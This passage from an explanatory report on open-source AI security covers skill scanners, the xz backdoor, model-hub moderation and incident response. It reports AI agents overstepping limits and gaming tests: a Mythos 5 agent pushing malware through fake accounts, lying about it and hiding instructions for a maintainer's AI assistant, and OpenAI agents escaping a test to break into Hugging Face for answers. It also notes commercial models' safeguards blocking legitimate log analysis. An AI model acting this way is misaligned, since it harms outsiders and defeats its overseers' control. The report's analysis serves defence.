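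Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results with human judgement. Two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing those results and decided which ones raised a concern serious enough to need human review. This category is broader than malicious skills.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that needed review |
| --- | --- | --- |
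| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Code analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Among skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% still needed review. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

The scanners also disagreed with one another. Of the 61,990 skills that all three covered, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. At 15 minutes per skill, one full-time reviewer would need about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years, to review all 24,148. Reviewing only the 446 would take less than three weeks but would miss most of the skills that need attention.

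None of this shows whether fewer people now install malicious skills. Outsiders will find that harder to check because, during Xiong and Zhang's research, the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want registries to block any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. Contributors published at least 26,229 skills on ClawHub in March. If the scanner flagged 13.4% of them, reviewers would have about 3,500 to check that month, which would take 880 hours, or five or six full-time jobs. A company could pay for that, but volunteers could not keep it up. Limiting new accounts and banning skills that rewrite themselves would shorten the queue. Agent developers can also help by making agents ask the user before running a command from a skill.

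### The xz backdoor

Anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, but a pull request changes a project's code only if a maintainer accepts it. An attacker therefore has to gain the maintainer's trust, and the best-known attempt to do so took more than two years.

Most versions of Linux include xz, a tool for compressing files. In 2022 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful patches since the previous autumn. Then other accounts with almost no history elsewhere began complaining on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and that xz needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

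In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where other developers were more likely to read it. Jia Tan then urged Linux distributions to adopt the new version. On 29 March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced that he had found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had slowed by half a second. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions, but few servers in ordinary use.

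Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and many people suspect the accounts that pressed Collin were part of the same operation. Jia Tan had spent two years earning a good track record, so relying on track records did not protect the project.

### The AI agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar over four days. The UK's AISI was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran 122 tests on seven models, gave the agents open internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real software project on GitHub.

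SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting a software project would give it control of the network it was supposed to attack. It submitted a pull request containing code to install malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent rewrote the code to look harmless and claimed that the earlier version was left over from private testing. A second account that the agent had created then joined the discussion, claiming to have reviewed the change and found it useful.

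Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent had also hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a post on another of the maintainer's projects.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It accepted some of the blame because a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by permitted means in some runs, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted this way even with the right instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that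 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

In October, AISI researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the agent from just before it submitted the pull request, this time with a simulated internet, and edited its notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the agent still attacked every time, although it usually answered correctly when they asked whether an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

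They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

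When Mythos 5 did give up, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a puzzle that prevented it from creating a GitHub account. These obstacles may therefore stop an agent when its training does not, and they require nothing from maintainers because the platform runs them. But they are unlikely to hold back more capable models for long, and in the real incident the agent managed to create several accounts.

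No one had asked this agent to deceive a maintainer, but a criminal could ask one to. The agent also acted quickly, which helped expose it. Jia Tan's operation took somebody years, whereas one person with a capable model might run dozens of helpful-looking contributor accounts at once and wait a year before using any of them in an attack. There is no public evidence yet that anyone has done this.

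### What a small project can do

The xz project was vulnerable because its only maintainer was exhausted. Any rule that takes more of a maintainer's time or drives away newcomers who might share the work can make that weakness worse.

Requiring two people to approve each change is the most obvious protection. Suppose a project receives 20 pull requests a month and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing every change a second time would take another ten hours a month, and many small projects have nobody to do it. If the rule covered only changes to build scripts, release files and data that reviewers can't read, perhaps four of the 20, the second reviews would take two hours. Newcomers would hardly notice, since few of them start with build scripts. The project has to choose the second reviewers in advance, because otherwise a fake account can volunteer, as one did in July. This rule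 would have made Jia Tan's work harder, but Jia Tan was already a maintainer, so Collin might have been the only other reviewer.

Checking contributors' identities would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose 40 newcomers a year send a first change and two of them eventually become maintainers. If an identity check put off half the newcomers, the project would gain one maintainer a year instead of two. Volunteers would also have to check and protect the documents, while a well-funded attacker could buy an identity. It makes more sense to check only the few people who will be able to publish releases, for example by having an existing maintainer meet them in person. That might take a day for each new maintainer, and the project would lose some good candidates who live far away or prefer a pseudonym.

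Some projects restrict AI-written submissions. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned them in 2024. A ban is hard to enforce and mainly restricts honest contributors, since an agent with a fake identity will ignore it. It also turns away newcomers who rely on AI to write code or to explain themselves in English. The volume of submissions is a better reason for limits. Contributors opened 16,859 pull requests on OpenClaw's main project in March 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang, and spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 2,800 hours. A project can reduce the load by allowing each newcomer only one open pull request at a time, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This takes almost no volunteer time and mainly slows down the most eager newcomers. It would not have stopped either attack, but a maintainer with fewer submissions can read each one more carefully.

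Many maintainers will use AI to help review pull requests, as Demir did. They should not let it accept changes or access passwords, since a pull request can contain instructions meant for the model.

With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, so volunteers can confirm that nobody altered the program between the source code and the download. Setting this up can take days or weeks for an awkward project, and somebody has to fix it when tools change, but it does not disadvantage newcomers. Reproducible builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor by themselves, because anyone who built the program from the compromised archive would have got the same backdoored result. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain automatically generated files that are not in the repository,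 so somebody would still have had to notice that the script was suspicious.

A project can also delay each new version for everyone except a few willing testers. This takes little extra work, though newcomers may be disappointed to wait weeks for their fix to reach most users. Freund announced the xz backdoor 34 days after the first version that contained it, so a month's delay would have been slightly too short. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes. If the project makes an exception for those, an attacker can claim to have one, so it makes sense to require a second reviewer for urgent releases.

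Collin and the maintainer in the July incident both faced accounts that posed as ordinary users and pressed for a change. A project can state on its front page that it has no deadlines and that asking for a faster decision won't bring one. This takes little time to write, and a tired volunteer can point to it when strangers complain.

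## Deciding which models a hub will host

Removing a working model can hurt people who use it honestly, whereas removing a virus hurts only the attacker. The hub's staff also can't see what anyone does with a model after downloading it. They need a rule about what to host, a way to find models that may break it, evidence of what those models are for, and a range of possible responses. They also have to explain their decisions and hear appeals.

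Hugging Face had no rule to follow when it faced such a decision in 2022. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hatred. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times. He also put it on the hub, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. Three days later the hub's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo. Staff later blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study or detect hate speech, but the staff could not find a licence or access control that would limit it to researchers.

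### Writing the rule

A hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, by misuse that has already come to light, or by what people will probably do with it. Intent is the easiest to check because makers usually describe it on the model's page, but they can lie. Known misuse is firmer evidence, but by then somebody has been harmed, and staff have to connect that harm to a particular model. Judging probable use can prevent harm, but it takes testing and foresight, and almost any capable model might fail this standard.

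Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value of its rules. The hub forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and all sexual content involving minors. On hacking, the May 2026 wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that "attempts to" generate malicious code. It is unclear how "attempts to" applies to a model, which generates code only when someone prompts it, so the second ban could cover almost no models or almost every model that can program.

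GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that encourage or suggest using AI to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub's staff consider a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites, as well as the help its maintainers give.

Suppose someone uploads a stripped version of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, and calls it a writing aid. The page links to a ransomware forum, and the uploader answers questions about getting past antivirus software. Staff who considered this context could remove the model but leave up an identical file whose uploader only helps people write dialogue. Treating the two uploaders differently is defensible, but anyone who wants the weights can still get them from the page that stays up.

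### Finding the models

Many developers advertise what their models do, so a keyword search can find those models. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs scan model cards for certain words, train classifiers to flag models for review, and hire staff to look for problem models.

Civitai, a hub for image models, shows the limits of relying on uploaders to label their models. In 2023 it promised that a person would review images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor, but it left the marking to the uploader. People who make abusive images are unlikely to mark their models, and some used coded names to hide whom a model depicted. Keyword searches will drive more makers to use coded names, though these also make models harder for their intended users to find.

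Outsiders can help if the hub tells them what evidence it needs. Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms for showing that a model has the potential for a certain harm or that people have misused it elsewhere. For a language model stripped of its safeguards, the form could include results from the same tests on that model and on models already available, which would help staff judge how much risk the model adds. A woman who finds a model made to produce sexual images of her should only have to provide a link to the page and a statement that she did not consent.

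### Choosing a response

Removal is only one of several options:

| Response | Effect on visitors | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attach a warning | They learn of the risk before downloading | Someone looking for a dangerous model may treat it as a recommendation |
| Hide the page from searches and rankings | They need a direct link | The maker may not notice, and so may never appeal |
| Switch off the browser demo | They need their own hardware and some skill | Somebody can set up a demo elsewhere |
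| Gate the files | They have to log in, accept conditions or ask permission | They can give false details |
| Remove the files | They have to look elsewhere | Honest users lose access too, and copies survive |

Hugging Face reserves the right to lower a page's visibility (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*). It also lets a model's maker require contact details from anyone who wants the files. Gorwa and Veale suggest this could amount to "friction theatre", because the hub doesn't verify the details.

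The best choice depends on who would misuse the model. Most people who want to make a fake nude of a classmate lack a powerful graphics chip and don't know how to set up a model, so switching off a demo could stop many of them. It would do little against a criminal gang that already rents servers.

### Explanations and appeals

In August 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political activities. They published a redacted copy of the removal request, but removed a similar tool named after Winnie-the-Pooh without publishing any request. After press coverage, the company revealed more of the first request and said the rightsholder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure.

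Satire like this is legitimate in many countries, and outsiders need to know whether a hub is enforcing its own rules or a government's. Gorwa and Veale doubt that hubs should volunteer to enforce unusual licences, and would at least limit enforcement to an approved list.

GitHub has a better appeals process than Hugging Face. Under GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement*, if the employee who made a decision would also reject the appeal, a different employee must review it independently. GitHub also publishes figures on appeals. It learned the value of reviewing its decisions in 2020, when the American recording industry got it to remove a program for downloading YouTube videos. GitHub took legal advice, restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar claims. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face users can email a complaint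 or go to a certified outside body that settles disputes. These options help, but volunteers can't argue well against a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

### What "designed for" means for a stripped model

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. That was about 0.2% of the models on the hub. The tags probably miss many, since by early March 10a Labs had already counted more repackaged copies than the number of models tagged in July.

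In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same maker still offered other stripped models there, including another version of GLM-5.3 available to anyone who accepted some conditions. A different maker described its GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Perhaps somebody had complained about only one. But if its policy prohibits the model it removed, it is hard to see how the policy could permit the one whose maker claimed it had produced ransomware.

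Even with consistent enforcement, a hub can usually learn little from a model file about what its maker wanted, because a model without refusals will answer a novelist and a criminal alike. The name and description reveal more, but they can mislead. "Offensive security", for example, is the normal term for the work of professionals who break into clients' systems with permission. Makers can also rewrite both in a minute, so a hub that acts only on wording will mostly get blander names and descriptions.

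GitHub faced the same problem with hacking tools. It hosts Metasploit, a toolkit that includes attack code used in the global WannaCry ransomware outbreak, because security testers rely on it. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, which criminals were already attacking. Researchers protested because they normally publish such code once a fix is out. GitHub first proposed banning tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower rule against attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Its staff can observe that without guessing at anyone's purpose. However, the same rule at a model hub would exempt nearly all stripped models, because people run them on their own machines.

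Another approach is to focus reviews on stripped versions of models that public institutes have found to be exceptionally capable. Stripping a small, old model adds hardly anything to what criminals already have, whereas GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits. Reviewing all 6,500 tagged models for 15 minutes each, which is too short to run tests, would take one person about 41 weeks. If 100 of them came from exceptionally capable models, the same person could spend a full day on each and finish in 20 weeks.

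This would be a better use of the staff's time, but removing the stripped versions would prevent less harm than it first appears, because the original GLM-5.3 is also on the hub and Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. To prevent that harm, the hub would have to gate the original as well, and lose many of the benefits of open weights.

### The dispute over hosting them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, calls safeguards "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will use it for harm. He is right that many people have innocent reasons for wanting such a model. Refusals can be useless or insulting to a crime writer, a doctor or a historian, and a company that trains a model has no special authority over what adults may read.

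The strongest practical reason to host open models is their use in security work. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). It used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model on its own computers kept stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, cites the episode as proof that open models make defence easier.

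It is good evidence for that claim, but weaker evidence for hosting models stripped of their safeguards. Hugging Face named GLM-5.2, not a stripped version, so an open model with its ordinary safeguards was apparently enough. A tester who has to write a working exploit for a client has a stronger case for using a model that never refuses. Hubs could offer such testers gated access, though people still learning the trade would find it harder to prove they should have it.

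Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model themselves. He objects to handing the result to everyone, and calls the hub's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". 10a Labs found that people who build applications tend to choose whichever stripped models are easiest to install, which partly supports him. But automated tools have also made stripping easier, so removing stripped models from a hub achieves less as more people become able to make their own.

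The disagreement extends to researchers such as Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 paper with colleagues helped lay the scientific foundations for stripping. He told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". Download counts can't settle the matter, because they don't show whether a novelist or an extortionist downloaded the file.

Given that uncertainty, hiding stripped models from general searches and rankings seems better than removing them all. People who know what they want could still get them, but fewer people would find them by chance. The hub could reserve gated access and removal for the most capable stripped models and for pages that promote crime. Hiding models would annoy some legitimate users and wouldn't stop determined attackers, so its value depends on how many attackers would give up if the models were harder to find.

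### Why sexual-image tools are different

Almost nobody publicly defends tools for making sexual images of a real person without consent. In eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*, Australia's online safety commissioner said such services have "absolutely no positive use case". No one needs these tools for honest work the way security testers need hacking tools. The person depicted can say whether she consented. When someone trains a model to reproduce one woman's body, the file name or training images usually reveal its purpose.

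*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Agreement on the rule hasn't led to reliable enforcement. In 2025, the AI news site Transformer found models on Hugging Face made to generate pornographic images of a teenage celebrity. The hub's policy clearly forbade them, but they were still up more than a week after Transformer reported them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the hub also had tools for making nude images of sitting members of Congress and a top American judge.

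Civitai changed its rules mainly in response to outsiders. It began in 2022 with almost no moderation and terms copied from other sites. Users complained, and in 2023, while seeking investors, it banned suggestive images of real people but still let users offer rewards for models that imitated particular people. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models of real people altogether. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Gorwa and Veale had suggested that pressure on payments might persuade a hub that resisted other demands.

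General image editors are harder to judge. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces, which are small applications that people can run in a browser on Hugging Face. They asked each of the nine models to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied. The same models can also remove a background or restore an old picture, so their purpose is as ambiguous as that of a stripped language model.

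Bouchaud and Semenzin also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for forbidden content, and none checked the requests. Finally, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests:

- About 789 (73%) were sexual.
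- About 655 asked the Space to undress or sexualise a person in the photograph, nearly always a woman.
- About 53 targeted a minor.

These figures count requests, not people, and someone who got an error may have tried again in different words. The researchers also couldn't tell how many photographs showed real people. Free Spaces may also attract people whose requests other services refuse, so the percentage may not apply to image editing in general. But whatever the percentage, it is alarming that Spaces nobody had advertised for sexual use received 53 requests for child abuse material in a week. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people, so a ban on celebrity models would do little for the victims of these tools.

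Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloads because Spaces run on its servers. The company acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but reportedly said that it could not filter requests or scan output across the whole site. Senator Margaret Hassan asked it to explain why it couldn't in a July letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company's objection is reasonable, since each Space runs its maker's own code and may handle images in its own way. But it could still require a standard filter in every image-editing Space above a certain number of users, or include one in the template that makers start from. Stable Diffusion already comes with a checker that blocks explicit images. Such a filter would also block nude images that consenting adults make of themselves, which Bouchaud and Semenzin don't object to, but those adults can run a model on their own computers.

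### What the law requires of hosts

Most laws in this area deal with images, or with people who offer a service, and only some clearly apply to a hub that stores model files:

| Law | What it means for a hub | Whether it covers model files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove an intimate image within 48 hours of the victim's notice | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Act quickly once it has specific knowledge of illegal content, or risk liability | Only if the file itself is illegal |
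| EU ban in the AI Act, since December 2026 | Forbids systems made to produce sexual images without consent, or without reasonable safeguards against it | Unclear; it fits running tools better |
| UK law on child abuse images | Treats data that can be turned into a realistic image as an image | Yes, for some models |
| Australia's online safety codes | Make uploaders reduce the risk of child abuse material, and enforce that duty | Yes |

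Congress passed the American act in 2025 (described at the time by ASIS International, an association of security professionals), and it now applies, according to *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds* (Vaswani, 2026). A hub could fully comply by deleting an image while continuing to host the model that made it. American law otherwise protects hosts from liability for most of what their users post.

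In Europe, a host usually becomes liable only if it knows about specific illegal content and fails to act. Gorwa and Veale point out that this works badly when staff would need to run a scientific test to tell whether a complaint about a model is true. The new ban on sexual-image tools could apply to a Space with no filter, but either the Space's maker or Hugging Face might count as the one offering it. The European Commission said in July that it was examining the AI Forensics findings, according to Brandstätter (2026) of the legal news service MLex.

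Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has gone furthest in dealing directly with Hugging Face. In 2025 it told the company that Australians had used models from its site to make child abuse material, including images of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require account holders worldwide to take steps to prevent this before uploading a model. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and doesn't act, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

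### Where removed models go

Deleting a popular model rarely destroys it. After Civitai's purge, 404 Media found about 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, using a list of deletions from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

About a tenth of the 50,000 models moved to the largest hub. The purge may have greatly reduced the supply, but people may have re-uploaded the most popular models. A tiny share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face, and if demand for models of real people is similarly concentrated, the re-uploaded tenth could satisfy most of it. Other models may have moved to smaller sites or private collections.

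Warnings of a new rule encourage users to save copies of models before they are removed. In 2023, one Civitai user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them. Civitai later launched private storage that keeps a model available to a user after its public page is gone. After the creator of an app that made women in photographs appear nude withdrew it in 2019, others rebuilt it and put it on GitHub. GitHub removed those copies, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there in 2023.

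Peer-to-peer networks, in which users send files directly to one another, have no central operator who can take anything down. People used one in 2023 to spread Meta's first Llama model, which the company had meant only for researchers. Somebody also launched a peer-to-peer marketplace for models that year, specifically to prevent moderation. Users who move from a hub to a peer-to-peer network also lose the hub's scans for malicious code.

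Web services have come back too. Three services that digitally undress people in photographs together had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Their operator withdrew them from the country in late 2025, but eSafety later reported that they had relaunched under a new owner, with some changes.

Removing a model may still be useful, because a tool that survives in an obscure place may have far fewer users, especially if most people only want a quick result. The use of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, suggests that convenience matters a great deal. By early January 2026 it was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026). Tools for undressing photographs had been available for years, so many of Grok's users had probably never looked for one. X later restricted the feature, although some users still got around the limits.

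Researchers could get better evidence by counting use in several places before and after a removal. A hub could publish how often people had downloaded the models it removed, and researchers could track copies on other sites. AI Forensics could also repeat its experiment after Hugging Face added filters. People had probably given up if the number of sexual requests fell sharply without rising on comparable sites, but had only moved if it rose elsewhere by the same amount.

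### What changes if Nvidia owns the hub

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed, so Hugging Face still makes these decisions. When Huang promised to keep the hub open, he did not explain who would write the content policy or hear appeals. He said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. Nvidia could also afford more reviewers.

Nvidia is also the largest contributor of models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. Its employees would decide what to do about competitors' models, or about a stripped version of one of Nvidia's. Such conflicts of interest can quickly damage trust. When GitHub, by then owned by Microsoft, removed code for attacking Microsoft Exchange, security researchers suspected that it was protecting its owner. The public consultation that followed led to a narrower policy.

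Some users already distrust the new arrangement. A commenter on Hugging Face called the purchase a "direct conflict of interest" and predicted slower downloads and new terms of service. Another wanted to replace central hubs with peer-to-peer sharing. If many builders left for such a network, the hub would lose much of its ability to scan files or persuade anyone to follow its rules.

Hugging Face could reduce that risk before the sale closes. It could publish the reason for every removal, consult builders before it changes a rule, and let someone outside Nvidia decide appeals over models that compete with Nvidia's own.

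## Responding together when something gets through

Scanners miss some malicious files and hub staff misjudge some models, so builders also need a plan for when people have already downloaded something harmful. Somebody has to report it, somebody else must confirm it, and the host must restrict or label it. Then people have to find the copies, warn whoever has one, and publish what they learned. In open-source AI, these jobs usually fall to several organisations that have no duty to help one another.

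### From the first report to the last warning

Suppose a user loads the compressed version of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, and her firewall shows it contacting a server she doesn't recognise. It is usually better for her to report this privately to the hub than to comment on the model's page. A comment would warn others fastest, but it would also tip off an attacker or, if she is wrong, damage an honest volunteer's reputation. Her report should include the file's hash and exact version, because the uploader can replace the file at any time. She should also tell the laboratory that trained Heron, which can't change the volunteer's page but can warn people who trust its name.

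The hub's staff then load the file on an isolated machine. They can block downloads before finishing this test, since a mistaken block sets the volunteer back only a day or two, while a delay could expose other users' passwords. They should not delete the file yet, because investigators will want it, and so will the volunteer if the alarm was false.

A complaint that a model is too dangerous to publish takes longer to confirm, because somebody has to test the model and compare it with others. A temporary block helps most in the first hours after release, while few people have the weights, and much less a month later.

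To find copies, staff can search for files with the same hash and for models that list the bad one as their parent. These searches will miss compressed copies with no recorded parent. Every hub also needs a public address where other sites can report copies, and someone to read those reports.

A hub can email people who were logged in when they downloaded the file, but not those who downloaded it anonymously or got it from a friend. If the hub deletes the page, these people will find no explanation when they come back. The hub could instead leave a notice at the same address, and make its download library display the notice whenever software requests the model. The notice has to include next steps. For example, if the file installed a password stealer, deleting the model won't remove the stealer, and users should change their passwords from a different computer.

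Finally, the hub should publish the hashes, account names and dates, and explain how the file got past its scanners, so that other sites can search for the same file. They don't need a working copy of the attack to do this.

An anonymous maker isn't always out of reach. The hub normally has an email address for the account, and an honest volunteer whose account somebody has stolen will want to help. If the maker is the attacker or has lost interest, others have to do all the work:

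| Step | Who can do it without the maker | What can stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive the report | The hub, or the laboratory that trained the original model | The person who noticed the problem may not know whom to tell |
| Confirm it | Hub staff or an outside security company | Testing a model's abilities takes time and expertise |
| Restrict or label the item | The hub that holds the page | Other sites make their own decisions |
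| Find copies and derivatives | Hubs and independent researchers | Nobody can see copies on private machines |
| Warn people who have it | The hub, and application builders for their own customers | Anonymous downloaders leave no address |
| Publish what happened | Anyone with the evidence | A company may prefer to keep embarrassing details private |

### Why a patch is not enough for weights

Ordinary software has an established procedure for handling security flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, and the two agree on a date to make it public, often within 90 days. The developer writes a fix, and the two then publish the flaw under a CVE number, a shared label that everyone can use to refer to it. Keeping the report private gives the developer time to write the fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline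 discourages the developer from ignoring the report.

This works for the software around a model, such as the Transformers library, and it can also work for a model that harms the people running it. If Heron leaked one customer's data to another, the laboratory could publish corrected weights, and application builders would want to switch as soon as they heard about the problem.

Publishing a fix doesn't work when the person running the model is the danger. If a flawed program is on 10,000 computers and half of the remaining vulnerable users install the fix each month, only about 156 will still have the flaw after six months. If a dangerous model is on the same number of computers and its developer publishes a safer version, most honest users may switch to it. But if 50 people downloaded the model to break into companies, all 50 will keep the old version.

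Deciding when to publish is also harder. Suppose a researcher discovers a simple way to get a public model to write much better attacks. Since no fix will reach the people she is worried about, she could instead wait for defences outside the model, such as updates to the programs it is good at attacking. If she finds the problem before release, she should immediately tell the developer, who can still hold back the weights.

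A CVE entry also normally identifies the affected product and versions. If a model has thousands of derivatives, somebody would have to test which of them share the problem, and some of the people who made them will no longer be reachable. A hub could start by warning everyone whose model lists the original as its parent and asking them to report whether their version is affected.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

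In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software, with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off and no direct internet access. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents escaped the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. The test was partly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

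The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised package server offline, reports a flaw to its developer, JFrog, and resumes testing |
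| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and begins stopping the test |
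| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own investigation to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI realised on 20 July, partly by luck, that its own agents were the intruder at Hugging Face. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

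Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. If the two companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier, although it isn't clear how much either had found by then. The delay mattered because the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

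OpenAI also had trouble passing warnings along internally. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, though another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test, and who decides when to notify outsiders. A small open-source project could settle most of this in half a page listing who reads reports, who can take down a file, and who contacts the hub.

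Hugging Face handled most of the response well. The intrusion was first detected by an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to Hugging Face, staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which is sensible because the attack happened over a weekend.

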